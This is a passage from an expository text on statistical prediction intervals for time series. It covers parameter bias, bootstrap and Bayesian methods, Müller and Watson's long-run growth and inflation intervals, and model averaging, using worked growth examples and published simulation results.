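where s is the estimated standard deviation of the shocks, g is the latest gap from the average and G is the sum of the squared past gaps. An autoregression breaks the assumptions behind this formula, because the values on the right-hand side of the equation are themselves past outcomes. But Helske, in *Prediction and interpolation of time series by state space models*, a doctoral thesis whose main article he wrote with Jukka Nyblom, found by simulation that it works well anyway. With 30 observations, its nominal 90% intervals covered close to 90% of outcomes for most values of φ, and 89.4% at φ = 0.9. Plug-in intervals covered less than 88%.

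For longer horizons the exact formulas become complicated even for an AR(1). The simple recipe widens the interval to reflect the scatter of the estimates, but it still uses the biased φ to calculate how fast shocks fade. A forecaster can correct φ first by adding the estimated bias. An estimate of 0.81 from 40 observations becomes 0.81 + (1 + 3 × 0.81)/40, or about 0.90. An estimate of 0.95 would become 1.05, which implies that shocks grow over time, so forecasters usually cap the corrected value at or just below 1. When the cap is needed, the record can't reliably show whether shocks fade at all.

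### Re-estimating the model on simulated records

The bootstrap is a way of learning how much an estimate varies by computing it again on many artificial data sets. The simulations in the previous section drew new shocks for the future but used the same fitted parameters in every run. Pascual, Romo and Ruiz (2004), in *Bootstrap Predictive Inference for ARIMA Processes*, also vary the parameters:

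1. Fit the model to the record and compute the residuals. Subtract their mean and scale them up slightly, because residuals tend to be smaller than the true shocks.
2. Create an artificial record of the same length by running the fitted equation on shocks drawn at random from the residuals.
3. Re-estimate the parameters on the artificial record.
4. Return to the last values of the actual series. Run the equation forward with the re-estimated parameters, adding a randomly drawn shock each period, and store the value at the horizon.
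5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about a thousand times. For a 95% interval, take the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the stored values.

In the growth example, the re-estimated drifts would have a standard deviation of about 0.47 log points, and the stored values would spread by roughly the amount the 1 + h/T formula gives.

An older method by Thombs and Schucany (1990) creates the artificial records backwards in time, so that every record ends with the observed values from which the forecast starts. This requires an equation that expresses each value in terms of later ones, which many models lack. Pascual and colleagues avoid this by using the observed values only in step 4, and in their simulations their simpler method did about as well or slightly better.

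Neither method removes the bias in φ. If the true φ is 0.9 and the estimate is 0.81, the artificial records come from a process with φ = 0.81, and the re-estimates from them average only about 0.72. A further correction uses this second drop, about 0.09, to estimate the first. The forecaster adds 0.09 to the original estimate, raising it to 0.90, then runs the five steps with the corrected value and corrects each re-estimate in the same way. According to *Robust bootstrap prediction intervals for univariate and multivariate autoregressive time series models* (2020), Clements and Taylor improved the coverage of bootstrap intervals in 2001 by correcting the parameters for bias, and Kim built intervals in 2004 from estimates designed to be unbiased in large samples.

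Helske is sceptical about the bootstrap as a general tool for time series. It can fail when a parameter lies at the edge of its permitted range, which often happens in short records, and it takes a lot of computing because the forecaster must refit the model to each artificial record.

### Bayesian predictive distributions

A Bayesian forecaster begins with a prior distribution, which gives probabilities for the parameter values before seeing the data, and updates it with the record to get a posterior distribution. The predictive distribution is the average of the forecasts from all possible parameter values, weighted by their posterior probabilities. For an autoregression with a flat prior, which favours no value of the coefficients, Helske and Nyblom compute it as follows:

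1. Fit the model by least squares.
2. Draw a value for the shock variance by dividing the sum of squared residuals by a random draw from a chi-squared distribution.
3. Draw a set of coefficients from a normal distribution centred on the estimates, with the spread that regression theory gives for that shock variance.
4. Compute the point forecast and σₕ for these parameters.
5. Repeat this many times. Each draw gives a probability that the outcome will fall below any chosen value. The limits of the 95% interval are the values at which the average of these probabilities is 2.5% and 97.5%.

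For the random walk with drift and a flat prior, this average can be computed exactly and gives the t interval above. In the growth example, that interval is 0.64 to 3.36 log points a year.

Koop, Osiewalski and Steel, in *Bayesian Long-Run Prediction in Time Series Models*, showed that priors which lead to nearly the same conclusions about the parameters can lead to very different long-run predictions. Helske and Nyblom, for example, forecast economic growth in Spain from 40 annual figures, 1962 to 2001. Ten years ahead, the upper limit of their 90% interval was 8.0% with a flat prior and 9.8% with Jeffreys's prior, a standard choice that gives more weight to values of φ near 1. The two priors had almost the same coverage in simulations from the fitted model, but Helske and Nyblom preferred the flat prior because the first observation in the Spanish record was unusually far from the average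 and had distorted the interval from Jeffreys's prior.

### How much the remedies recover

In simulations the true model is known, so a shortfall in coverage comes from estimation. *Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Non-linear Autoregressive Models* (2023) includes a control in which intervals simulated from the true model and the true shock distribution had close to the right coverage, even in short samples.

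Pascual and colleagues simulated a persistent series with normal shocks and computed nominal 80% intervals for three periods ahead. Each value in the series depended on the previous two, and the slowest-fading component kept 95% of its size from one period to the next.

| Observations | Plug-in | Thombs and Schucany | Pascual and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 70.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| 50 | 75.7% | 75.2% | 76.9% |
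| 100 | 78.0% | 77.6% | 78.3% |

With 25 observations, re-estimating the model recovered only about a third of the missing coverage, and the Thombs and Schucany method recovered almost none, probably because both start from a fitted model that already understates persistence.

The bootstrap can even do worse than the plug-in method. For a different model with normal shocks, nominal 95% intervals one period ahead covered 93.3% of outcomes with the plug-in method and 91.6% with the bootstrap. Normal quantiles were exactly right for these data, while 25 residuals are too few to estimate the tails well. In the same experiment, the plug-in intervals for three periods ahead were much too wide even with 100 observations, averaging 27.7 compared with 19.7 from the standard formula with the true parameters. Parameter error shrinks as the record grows, so the excess width more likely comes from how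 those intervals were calculated.

*Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models* (Snyder, Ord and Koehler, 1997) tested the version of the Holt-Winters method in which seasonal effects add to the level. It compared plug-in intervals with an analytic correction and a Bayesian simulation, and averaged the results over nominal levels of 90%, 95% and 99%. The table gives coverage as a percentage of the nominal level, so 100 would be perfect.

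| Data and length of record | Plug-in | Analytic correction | Bayesian simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, 16 observations | 68 | 84 | 89 |
| Quarterly, 36 observations | 83 | 89 | 91 |
| Quarterly, 72 observations | 92 | 95 | 95 |
| Monthly, 36 observations | 76 | 83 | 96 |
| Monthly, 72 observations | 90 | 93 | 95 |

Both corrections helped far more here than the bootstrap did in the persistent series. The starting point was also worse, because a seasonal model has many quantities to estimate and 16 quarters contain only four examples of each season. With 36 quarterly observations, plug-in intervals averaged 83 on this scale but had a median of 89, because a minority of records produced very poor intervals. A forecaster with a single series cannot tell directly whether it is one of them.

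Helske and Nyblom's simulations of 30-observation series suggest that the Bayesian approach is a good default for autoregressions. For series with moderate persistence, its coverage was close to the nominal 90% at every horizon up to ten periods. For more persistent series, its coverage fell below 90%, but plug-in intervals did much worse, especially at longer horizons.

### When parameter error is small

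Chatfield's rule of thumb is that parameter error matters mainly when there are fewer than about 50 observations. The simulations support this for forecasts one period ahead from a simple model. Helske and Nyblom fitted an AR(1) to 40 years of British growth and estimated φ at 0.35. If that model were true, plug-in 90% intervals would cover 88.3% of outcomes one year ahead and 88.1% ten years ahead. For Spain, with an estimated φ of 0.65, coverage would be 88.1% and 85.0%.

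But 50 observations are not always enough. For a random walk with drift, the size of the correction depends on h/T, the ratio of the forecast horizon to the length of the record. A forecast 200 years ahead from 200 years of data needs an interval 1.41 times as wide as the plug-in interval, and so does a forecast 40 years ahead from 40 years of data. If the horizon is no more than a tenth of the record, the correction widens the interval by less than 5%.

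For an AR(1), the threshold depends on φ. The table shows how much the bias in the estimate of φ alone narrows a plug-in interval at long horizons. It uses the (1 + 3φ)/T approximation, which becomes less accurate as φ approaches 1.

| True φ | T = 40 | T = 100 | T = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% too narrow | 2% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 26% | 14% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 40% | 24% | 15% |

When φ = 0.5, a forecaster can ignore the bias even with only 40 observations, but when φ = 0.95, the interval is still about a quarter too narrow with 100. The forecaster doesn't know φ, though, and a low estimate from a short record may come from a highly persistent series.

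Correcting for parameter error does not protect against other sources of error. The period covered by Helske and Nyblom's ten-year forecasts from 2001 included the financial crisis. Ten years ahead, their Bayesian 90% intervals with a flat prior were 8% wider than the plug-in intervals for Britain and 15% wider for Spain, but growth in 2009 fell below the lower limit in both countries. The intervals would have needed nominal levels of about 99.8% for Britain and 99.2% for Spain to reach the 2009 figures.

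## Long horizons and unknown persistence

The corrected growth interval, 1.3 to 3.8 times today's level after 40 years, is still based on the assumption that growth is independent from year to year. If good years tend to follow good years, runs of good and bad years take longer to cancel out, so the past average is a less reliable estimate of long-run growth and the future average is harder to predict. Forecasters can rarely measure this tendency well, because it shows up in movements that last for decades, and a short record contains only a few.

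### How much a record holds about the long run

In *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, Müller and Watson (2016) used American quarterly series from 1947 to 2014. The 272 observations span 68 years, which contain fewer than three separate 25-year periods. Starting a new 25-year window every quarter would give 173 windows, but neighbouring windows would share 99 of their 100 quarters, so the extra windows would add very little information.

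The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give as precise an estimate of the average as the actual, correlated ones do. For an AR(1) process with T observations and autoregressive coefficient φ, it is about T(1 − φ)/(1 + φ). Forty years of annual data are equivalent to about 22 independent years if φ = 0.3, but only between two and three if φ = 0.9.

The long-run standard deviation expresses the same idea in the units of the series. Take the average of n consecutive values and multiply the standard deviation of that average by √n. As n grows, the result settles at the long-run standard deviation. For independent values it equals the ordinary standard deviation, and for positively correlated values it is larger. For an AR(1) the formula is

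long-run standard deviation = s × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))

where s is the ordinary standard deviation of the series. This is the same as the standard deviation of one shock divided by 1 − φ, because a shock eventually moves the running total by 1/(1 − φ) times its own size.

American growth has been only mildly correlated over time by this measure. Müller and Watson estimate that the standard deviation of annual growth in output per person was 2.4% for 1947 to 2014, and the long-run standard deviation was 2.6%. For 1901 to 1946, the figures were 7.8% and 8.5%.

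### Forty years of growth with correlated years

Suppose the 40 growth rates in the running example have a correlation of 0.3 between one year and the next. The long-run standard deviation is then 3.0 × √(1.3/0.7), or 4.1 log points. Using 4.1 instead of 3.0 in the formula for a random walk with an estimated drift raises the standard deviation of the 40-year forecast error from 26.8 to 36.6 log points. The 95% interval for total growth becomes 80 ± 74 log points, which is about a third wider. The interval for the level in 40 years now runs from 1.06 to 4.7 times today's level, and the chance that the level will be at most 1.5 times today's rises from about 7.5% to about 14%.

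The forecaster would not know that the correlation is 0.3. An estimate from 40 observations has a standard error of about 0.15, so an estimate of 0.3 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from 0 to 0.6.

| True correlation | Effective sample size | Long-run standard deviation | Average growth a year, 95% interval | Level after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 3.0 | 0.6 to 3.4 | 1.3 to 3.8 |
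| 0.3 | 22 | 4.1 | 0.2 to 3.8 | 1.1 to 4.7 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 6.0 | −0.7 to 4.7 | 0.8 to 6.6 |

The formula holds for long horizons and slightly overstates the width at 40 years, by about 4% in the last row. The interval is still twice as wide in the last row as in the first, and we cannot firmly rule out either row from the record.

### Two models that fit the same record

In all three rows the effect of a shock on growth dies out within a few years, but for many series the forecaster cannot be sure that it will. Chatfield illustrates the problem with two models he fitted to one series, an example first published in *Calculating Interval Forecasts* (1993). One was a stationary AR(2), in which each value depends on the previous two. The other was an ARIMA(1,1,0), in which each *change* depends on the previous change, so the level has no average to return to.

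The two models are closer relatives than their names suggest. If the change in an ARIMA(1,1,0) carries over half of the previous change, then

xₜ = 1.5xₜ₋₁ − 0.5xₜ₋₂ + εₜ

This is an AR(2) whose two coefficients add up to exactly 1. A stationary AR(2) with similar behaviour, measured as gaps from its average, is

xₜ = 1.4xₜ₋₁ − 0.45xₜ₋₂ + εₜ

Here the coefficients add up to 0.95. If the series has been g above its average for two periods, the stationary model gives a forecast gap of 0.95g and the ARIMA model gives g. A typical gap in the stationary series is about 4.3 times the size of a typical shock, so the two forecasts usually differ by about a fifth of a shock. Forty noisy observations are a weak basis for detecting a difference that small. The standard deviation of the forecast error, as a multiple of one shock's, shows how much it matters later on:

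| Model | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 10 | h = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary AR(2) | 1 | 1.72 | 3.91 | 4.30 |
| ARIMA(1,1,0) | 1 | 1.80 | 5.77 | 12.38 |

Two periods ahead the intervals are almost the same. Forty periods ahead one is nearly three times as wide as the other.

In Chatfield's example both models fitted plausibly, but the ARIMA intervals were much wider. The series then rose sharply towards the end of the data, and the point forecasts were generally poor. Chatfield judged the wider intervals more realistic and noted that the difference between the two models was much larger than parameter error could produce. The narrow intervals were the misleading ones here, although analysts sometimes treat a wide interval as a sign that they have failed to find the right model.

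The same ambiguity can arise inside a growth rate. Suppose that annual growth in the running example is mostly independent noise, but that its average also drifts in a random walk, by about 0.15 log points a year. Over a 40-year record, the drift would account for less than 2% of the variance of the growth rates, too little to notice on a chart. But it would raise the standard deviation of total growth over the next 40 years from 26.8 to about 40 log points, a larger increase than from a correlation of 0.3. The forecaster would be less sure of the current average, the average would keep moving, and both errors would build up year after year.

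### Müller and Watson's method

When the persistence of a series is unknown, a forecaster can assume one pattern of persistence, which may be wrong, or allow for many at once, as Müller and Watson do. They forecast the average value of a series, such as growth or inflation, over the next h periods, where h is a sizeable fraction of the record's length.

A simpler approach would be to choose one flexible model with normal shocks, put a prior on its parameters and compute a Bayesian interval. *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Prediction* (Mueller and Watson, 2013), an earlier version of the work, lists five objections to this. Two of them are that a single parameter would govern both the short-run and the long-run behaviour of the series, and that the interval would have the right coverage only on average over the prior. Mueller and Watson's own method has four steps.

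**Reduce the record to slow-moving averages.** The forecaster computes the ordinary average of the series and twelve weighted averages. The weights in the j-th one follow a cosine wave:

Xⱼ = (1/T) × Σ √2 cos(jπ(t − ½)/T) xₜ

The wave for j = 1 falls steadily from the start of the record to the end, so X₁ is large if early values were higher than late ones. The wave for j = 2 compares the two ends of the record with the middle. The wave for j = 12 completes six cycles, each about 11 years long in a 68-year record. Stopping at j = 12 leaves out faster movements, including most of the business cycle.

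This deliberately discards most of the data. For a forecast half as long as the record, nearly all the uncertainty comes from cycles longer than a sixth of the record, and twelve averages are enough to capture them. Quarter-to-quarter movements would help only if the forecaster knew exactly how short-run behaviour relates to long-run behaviour, and a wrong assumption about this relationship would distort the interval. Averages are also close to normally distributed, which makes the later steps tractable.

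Using twelve averages is a compromise between shorter intervals and the risk of fitting the wrong model to faster movements. Using 24 would shorten a 90% interval by only 3% for a series without long-run persistence and by about 8% when the persistence is unknown. Müller and Watson did not think this gain was worth the added risk.

A family of persistence patterns can be defined mainly by a parameter d. When d = 0, the effects of shocks die out fast enough for the long-run standard deviation to describe the uncertainty, as in the correlated growth example. When d = 1, the series behaves like a random walk. When d is between 0 and 1, shocks fade, but more slowly than in an ordinary autoregression. When d is negative, later movements partly reverse a shock, so a slump in growth is followed by some catching up. Two further parameters cover series that revert to their average very slowly and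 series that combine noise with a drifting average like the one described above.

For any given pattern, the interval follows from standard theory, with a t distribution that has 12 degrees of freedom because there are twelve averages. If d = 0 it is simple:

past average ± t × (long-run standard deviation) × √(1/T + 1/h)

The forecaster estimates the long-run standard deviation from the sizes of the twelve averages. With only twelve, the 95% multiplier is 2.18, compared with 2.02 for 40 independent observations. In the growth example with a long-run standard deviation of 4.1, the larger multiplier alone widens the range for the level to between 1.0 and 4.9 times today's level.

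Müller and Watson give equal prior weight to every value of the persistence parameter d between −0.4 and 1.0, then use the twelve averages to update the weights. For growth in output per person, values from −0.4 to 0.2 fit reasonably well, and the observed averages were at least 20 times as likely under d = 0 as under any value above 0.6. For inflation, the best-fitting value was 0.65, which made the averages about ten times as likely as d = 0 did. The Bayesian interval comes from the predictive distribution averaged over d with the updated weights.

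A Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average over the prior, but it can cover too little for a particular kind of series. For a horizon half as long as the record, nominal 90% Bayesian intervals covered as little as 81% of outcomes under the least favourable pattern, and nominal 67% intervals as little as 54%. Müller and Watson therefore widen each interval until its coverage is at least the nominal level for every pattern in the family. Of the intervals that meet this requirement, they choose those with the smallest average length, scaled so that highly persistent series, whose intervals are always long, do not dominate the average.

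They also require the enlarged interval to contain the Bayesian one. Without that condition, the procedure could produce unreasonably short or even empty intervals for some records and compensate with long ones for others. Coverage is hardest to guarantee for series that are mostly noise around a slowly drifting average, because the noise hides the drift.

### Their intervals for growth and inflation

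The table gives 25-year intervals, in percent, for average annual rates in the United States from 2014 to 2039. "No persistence" means d = 0, and "robust" means the Bayesian interval after widening.

| Series and nominal level | No persistence | Bayesian | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person, 67% | 1.4 to 2.5 | 1.3 to 2.6 | 1.2 to 2.6 |
| Output per person, 90% | 0.9 to 3.0 | 0.7 to 3.0 | −0.3 to 3.0 |
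| Inflation, 67% | 2.3 to 4.8 | 0.3 to 4.8 | 0.3 to 4.8 |
| Inflation, 90% | 1.4 to 5.7 | −1.8 to 6.5 | −2.6 to 6.8 |

The assumption about persistence matters a great deal for inflation, but for output per person it hardly matters except at the lower end of the 90% interval. A forecaster who assumed that inflation had no persistence would have centred the interval on the average since 1947, which includes the high inflation of the 1970s, and would have given very little chance to 25 years of inflation near 1%. The other two intervals start from the low inflation at the end of the record and allow for a long period of falling prices.

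That may look excessive, but Müller and Watson defend it with two comparisons. From 2003 to 2013, Japan's average inflation over the preceding ten years was always below zero. Prices of financial contracts tied to future inflation implied, on average during 2011, a 15% chance that American prices would fall over ten years and a 30% chance that inflation would average more than 4%. The Bayesian method gave 11% and 28%. Contract prices also include what investors pay for protection, so they are not pure forecasts, but the agreement is still reassuring.

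Persistence also determines whether intervals narrow or widen as the horizon grows. These are the 67% Bayesian intervals for average annual rates:

| Series | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person | 1.1 to 3.0 | 1.3 to 2.6 | 1.5 to 2.4 | 1.5 to 2.4 |
| Output per hour worked | 0.8 to 2.6 | 1.0 to 2.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 | 1.3 to 2.5 |
| Population | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.4 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 1.3 |
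| Consumer prices | 0.4 to 4.5 | 0.3 to 4.8 | 0.2 to 5.1 | 0.1 to 5.3 |

Growth in output per person has little persistence, so good and bad decades partly cancel out. Population growth behaves almost like a random walk, with long swings due to births and immigration, and its forecast range keeps widening as the horizon lengthens.

The robust guarantee widens the intervals most at long horizons and high nominal levels. For growth in output per person over 75 years, the 90% Bayesian interval is 0.9% to 2.7% a year and the robust one is −0.9% to 3.2%. After 75 years, output per person would be 2 to 8 times today's level under the Bayesian interval and 0.5 to 11 times under the robust one. The robust lower limit allows for a kind of persistence that the postwar record makes unlikely but does not rule out. At horizons up to 25 years, the two methods give nearly identical 67% intervals, so the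 choice of method matters much less to a planner who uses those.

### A test on daily data

Output records are too short to check 25-year forecasts on many separate occasions. Müller and Watson got around this by noting that a horizon is long only relative to the length of the record. Half a year is a long horizon for a forecaster with one year of daily data, and daily financial series contain many such years, so long-horizon forecasts can be checked on them repeatedly.

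They took each run of 260 trading days as a record and forecast the average over the next 130. This gave 178 non-overlapping forecasts for American stock returns from 1926 to 2014 and 115 for the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills from 1954 to 2014. They also forecast squared stock returns, a measure of market volatility. The table shows the coverage of nominal 90% intervals.

| Method | Stock returns | Squared returns | Treasury bill rate |
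|---|---|---|---|
| No persistence | 88% | 69% | 24% |
| Bayesian | 92% | 84% | 73% |
| Robust | 93% | 88% | 85% |

Stock returns have so little persistence that all three methods worked. Treasury bill rates drift for months or years, so last year's average is a poor guide to the next half-year. Intervals built around that average were centered in the wrong place and far too narrow, and their coverage was 24%. This is an extreme case, because few forecasters would assume that an interest rate has no persistence. Squared returns are a more useful example because their persistence is easier to overlook.

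Even the robust intervals had only 85% coverage for Treasury bills. The spread of daily rate movements also changed over the decades, and the family of patterns does not fully allow for that. In simulations where a series' average or volatility shifted at random dates, nominal 90% robust intervals had coverage of 79% to 95%, depending on the kind of series.

### The view from 1946

Changing volatility can also make an interval too wide. Müller and Watson imagined a forecaster at the end of 1946 using 46 years of American data to forecast the next 46. Output per person had grown by an average of 1.86% a year, with a long-run standard deviation of 8.5%. Assuming no persistence, the 67% interval for average growth runs from 0.1% to 3.7% a year. Actual growth from 1947 to 1992 averaged 2.1%. Had the forecaster known that the long-run standard deviation would fall to 2.6%, the interval would have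 been 1.3% to 2.4%.

Müller and Watson call the 1946 interval implausibly wide in hindsight but more reasonable at the time, when many forecasters expected a return to the stagnation of the 1930s and others expected rapid growth. A single outcome near the middle of an interval does not prove that the interval was too wide. The threefold fall in volatility is stronger evidence, but a forecaster in 1946 could only have guessed at it. Conversely, a forecaster who relies on a calm record will produce intervals that are too narrow if the volatility of the early twentieth century returns.

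### The Congressional Budget Office's 75-year interval

The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares economic and budget forecasts for the US Congress, projects growth over 75 years to judge whether the Social Security pension fund will stay solvent. In 2005 it published an 80% interval for growth in output per person over the 75 years from 2004. Müller and Watson's 80% Bayesian interval for 75 years, based on data through 2014, is roughly the same, at 1.3% to 2.5% a year.

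The two agree even though their methods differ. The Office simulated a plug-in interval from its long-run model, which made the range too narrow because such an interval ignores parameter error. It also assumed that growth has no long-run persistence of any kind. This made the range wider, because it left out the negative values of d to which Müller and Watson's method gives some weight, and under which slow decades tend to be followed by faster ones. The two differences happened to be about the same size and cancelled out, but they might not for another series. For inflation, for instance, ignoring persistence and ignoring parameter error would both make the interval too narrow.

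### Scoring the ten-year intervals

Müller and Watson's data ended in 2014, so their ten-year intervals can now be checked against official figures. For consumer price inflation, the 67% interval was 0.4% to 4.5% a year and the 90% Bayesian interval was −1.2% to 6.0%. The index averaged 236.1 in the last quarter of 2014, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers*, and 315.6 in the last quarter of 2024, according to monthly figures from the Michigan Senate Fiscal Agency. That is inflation of 2.9% a year, well inside both intervals, even though prices rose by 8.0% in 2022 alone.

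For output per person, the 67% interval was 1.1% to 3.0% a year and the 90% interval was 0.3% to 3.7%. The Dangerous Economist (2021), a blog that reproduces official figures, lists real output per person of 54,367 dollars in 2015 and 58,164 dollars in 2019. FRED's *Real gross domestic product per capita* shows growth of −2.6% in 2020, 5.8% in 2021, and about 2% in each of the next three years. These figures imply average growth of 1.7% a year from 2015 to 2024. The ten-year average would fall outside the 67% interval only if growth in 2015 had been below −4.5% or above 14.5%, and it was neither. Growth has stayed in the same range since, at 1.8% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to FRED.

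Two hits are weak evidence, because two independent outcomes would both land inside the intervals 25% of the time even if the intervals covered only half of all outcomes. The decade also gives little basis for choosing between the methods, because average inflation of 2.9% lies inside the 25-year range that assumes no persistence as well.

### Many countries at once

Data from more countries can provide more evidence about the long run. *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) extends Müller and Watson's approach to 113 countries, using data that start as early as 1900 and end in 2017. The National Academy of Sciences had recommended that approach in 2017 for the growth projections used to estimate the cost of carbon emissions. Those projections must cover every region and reach centuries ahead.

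In their model, output per person in each country is the sum of a worldwide growth path and the country's own distance from that path. The worldwide growth rate may drift, and the distances shrink very slowly. The half-life is the time after which the correlation between a country's present and future distance falls to one half. Its 90% interval, pooled across countries, ran from 78 to 502 years, so some countries may show no sign of catching up in a century of data. The model also lets groups of countries move together, and the estimated groups matched familiar ones, such as fast-growing Asian economies and the former Soviet bloc.

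The resulting 67% intervals for the United States are 0.6% to 2.7% a year over 50 years and 0.7% to 2.6% over 100 years. At the 100-year rates, output per person a century from now would be between 2 and 13 times today's. The 50-year interval is more than twice as wide as the 2016 Bayesian interval of 1.5% to 2.4%, and closer to the robust one of 0.7% to 2.4%. The larger data set did not produce a narrower interval for the United States than the postwar American record alone, mainly because the new model lets the underlying growth rate drift.

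Within the new model, however, the extra countries helped. When Müller and colleagues gave it data from only one country at a time, the intervals were usually much wider and some central forecasts were hard to believe. From South Korea's record alone, the central forecast was that the country would be more than six times as rich as the United States after 100 years. For countries such as Denmark and Ecuador, the single-country and multi-country forecasts were similar.

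They checked the model by fitting it to data up to 1977, 1987 and 1997, and comparing its forecasts for the following 20 to 40 years with what happened. The forecasts from 1987 and 1997 were reasonably well calibrated. Those from 1977 were too optimistic about countries' positions relative to the worldwide path, and roughly half of the outcomes fell in the lowest quarter of the forecast distributions. Each comparison covers 113 countries but far fewer independent outcomes, since neighbouring economies often boom and slump together.

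The forecaster must specify how much the worldwide growth rate drifts, but 118 years of data gave almost no information about this, and the posterior distribution was nearly the same as the prior. Müller and colleagues tried priors that favoured more drift and less drift. Favouring more drift widened the 100-year intervals and lowered the central forecast, because it gave more weight to the slow growth of the last 25 years. The published version, *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2022), still describes the uncertainty about growth over the next century as very wide.

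## Allowing for doubt about the model

Most of the intervals so far assume that the form of the model is known. In practice, forecasters usually fit several forms to the record, keep the one that fits best, and compute the interval as if they had known that form from the start. Chatfield calls this illogical, because forecasters who search for a model are admitting that they don't know it.

Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, describes forecasting from a single selected model as giving that model's structure a probability of 1. The prediction interval may still allow for error in the model's parameters, but it ignores the rival models and their forecasts.

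### What the search does to an interval

Suppose the 40 growth rates come from a process with a true correlation of 0.3 between successive years. A careful forecaster estimates the correlation and keeps it in the model only if it is significant at the 5% level, which with 40 observations requires an estimate above about 0.31. Estimates from such short records average about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.15, so the forecaster drops the real correlation about two times in three. In those cases, the forecaster treats the years as independent and reports the interval of 1.3 to 3.8 times today's level after 40 years. This nominal 95% interval covers only about 86% of outcomes.

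Selection also inflates the estimates that are kept. In the remaining third of records, the estimated correlation is above 0.31, so it is always higher than the true value. Chatfield uses an existing term, the optimism principle, for the way a chosen model's fit makes it look better than it is.

Draper recounts an experiment by Adams (1991) that shows how large this effect can be. Adams simulated data sets of 10 to 70 observations in which the predictors had no relation to the outcome. He applied 114 strategies for building a regression, combining different ways of dropping outliers, selecting variables and transforming the data. The p-value, the probability of getting a fit at least that good by chance, should have averaged 0.5. It averaged below 0.01 for every strategy that selected variables, and well below 0.001 for the most opportunistic ones.

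On his blog, freerangestats.info, the statistician Peter Ellis measured the effect of having to choose the model when forecasting time series. He generated 10,000 series of 100 observations from an ARIMA(1,1,1) model, in which each change depends on the previous change and the previous shock. He used the first 90 observations of each series to forecast the last 10, in two ways. In one, he specified the correct form of the model, and the software estimated only the coefficients. In the other, an automatic routine also had to choose how many past values and shocks to include and how many times to difference the series.

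When the model's form was known, the 80% and 95% intervals covered only slightly less than 80% and 95% of outcomes. When the form was chosen automatically, coverage was noticeably lower, and the shortfall grew with the horizon. Ellis suspects that the choice of differencing caused most of the shortfall, since it determines which shocks the model treats as permanent. Real forecasters should expect even lower coverage, because his routine was choosing within the right family of models, nothing changed between the fitting and test periods, and each record was more than twice as long as the growth series.

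Holding back part of the data to check the chosen model is a common remedy, but Draper points out that a small sample may have too few values both to choose a model and to check it. The forecaster can also extend the bootstrap from the section on parameter error. This means repeating the whole model search on each artificial record, instead of only re-estimating the coefficients, and pooling the resulting forecasts. Their spread then includes the variation from choosing different models on different records.

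### Averaging over several models

Bayesian model averaging keeps several models and mixes their forecasts. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of probabilistic forecasting, gives the mixed distribution as

p(y) = w₁g₁(y) + w₂g₂(y) + … + w_K g_K(y)

Here gₖ is the forecast distribution from model k, and the weights wₖ are positive or zero and add up to 1. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the candidate models and give each a prior probability.
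2. Fit each model and compute its forecast distribution, including parameter error.
3. For each model, compute the marginal likelihood, which is how probable the model made the observed record, averaged over the prior distribution of its parameters.
4. Multiply each marginal likelihood by the model's prior probability, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. These are the weights.
5. Pick a model at random according to the weights and draw a value from its forecast distribution. Repeat this many thousands of times and read the interval from the quantiles of the draws.

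Step 3 penalises flexible models because they spread their probability over many possible records and so give less to the one that occurred. Draper uses an approximation in which each extra parameter divides a model's weight by √(T/2π), though a better fit can offset this. With T = 40 observations, the divisor is 2.5. A more common version leaves out the 2π, which makes the divisor 6.3. The two versions differ by a factor of 2.5 per parameter, so a short record determines the weights only roughly.

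In the growth example, suppose the forecaster considers two models. The steady model has one average for the whole record and predicts growth of 2.0 log points a year over the next 40 years. The slowdown model assumes that growth has fallen and predicts 1.0. Each forecast has a standard deviation of 0.67, which is the earlier 26.8 log points divided by 40 years. The weights are 0.6 and 0.4. If the prior probabilities were equal, this means the record was 1.5 times as probable under the steady model. The combined forecast is then:

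- mean: 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 1.6
- variance within models: 0.67² = 0.45
- variance between models: 0.6 × (2.0 − 1.6)² + 0.4 × (1.0 − 1.6)² = 0.24
- total variance: 0.69, so the standard deviation is 0.83

Choosing the steady model and forgetting the other sets the between-model variance to zero.

| Forecast | Average growth a year, 95% interval | Level after 40 years | Chance the level is at most 1.5 times today's |
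|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model alone | 0.6 to 3.4 | 1.3 to 3.8 | 7.5% |
| Slowdown model alone | −0.4 to 2.4 | 0.9 to 2.6 | 51% |
| Both, weighted 0.6 and 0.4 | −0.1 to 3.2 | 1.0 to 3.6 | 25% |

If the weights are right, the steady model's 95% interval covers only about 85% of outcomes. Averaging widens the interval and also shifts it down, and the shift matters more to a planner worried about slow growth.

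Models with nearly equal weights can still give very different forecasts. Draper's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in January 1986 because rubber seals failed. The forecast temperature was 31°F, and no earlier shuttle had flown below 53°F. Draper used data from the 23 earlier flights to fit six equations for the chance of damage to a seal. Five of them fitted practically equally well over the observed temperatures, but at 31°F their average estimates ran from 0.54 to 0.97. Differences between equations made up about 30% of the total variance. A forecast 40 years ahead from 40 years of data is a similar extrapolation.

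### The price of oil in 1986

Draper's main example began in 1980, when the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University assembled 43 economists and energy experts to forecast world oil prices from 1981 to 2020. The group ran ten econometric models under each of twelve scenarios, or sets of assumptions about supply, demand and economic growth. It described one, the reference scenario, as a "plausible median case" and warned readers not to treat its projections as forecasts. But in its final report the group focused on that scenario and concluded that the main uncertainty was how fast prices would rise.

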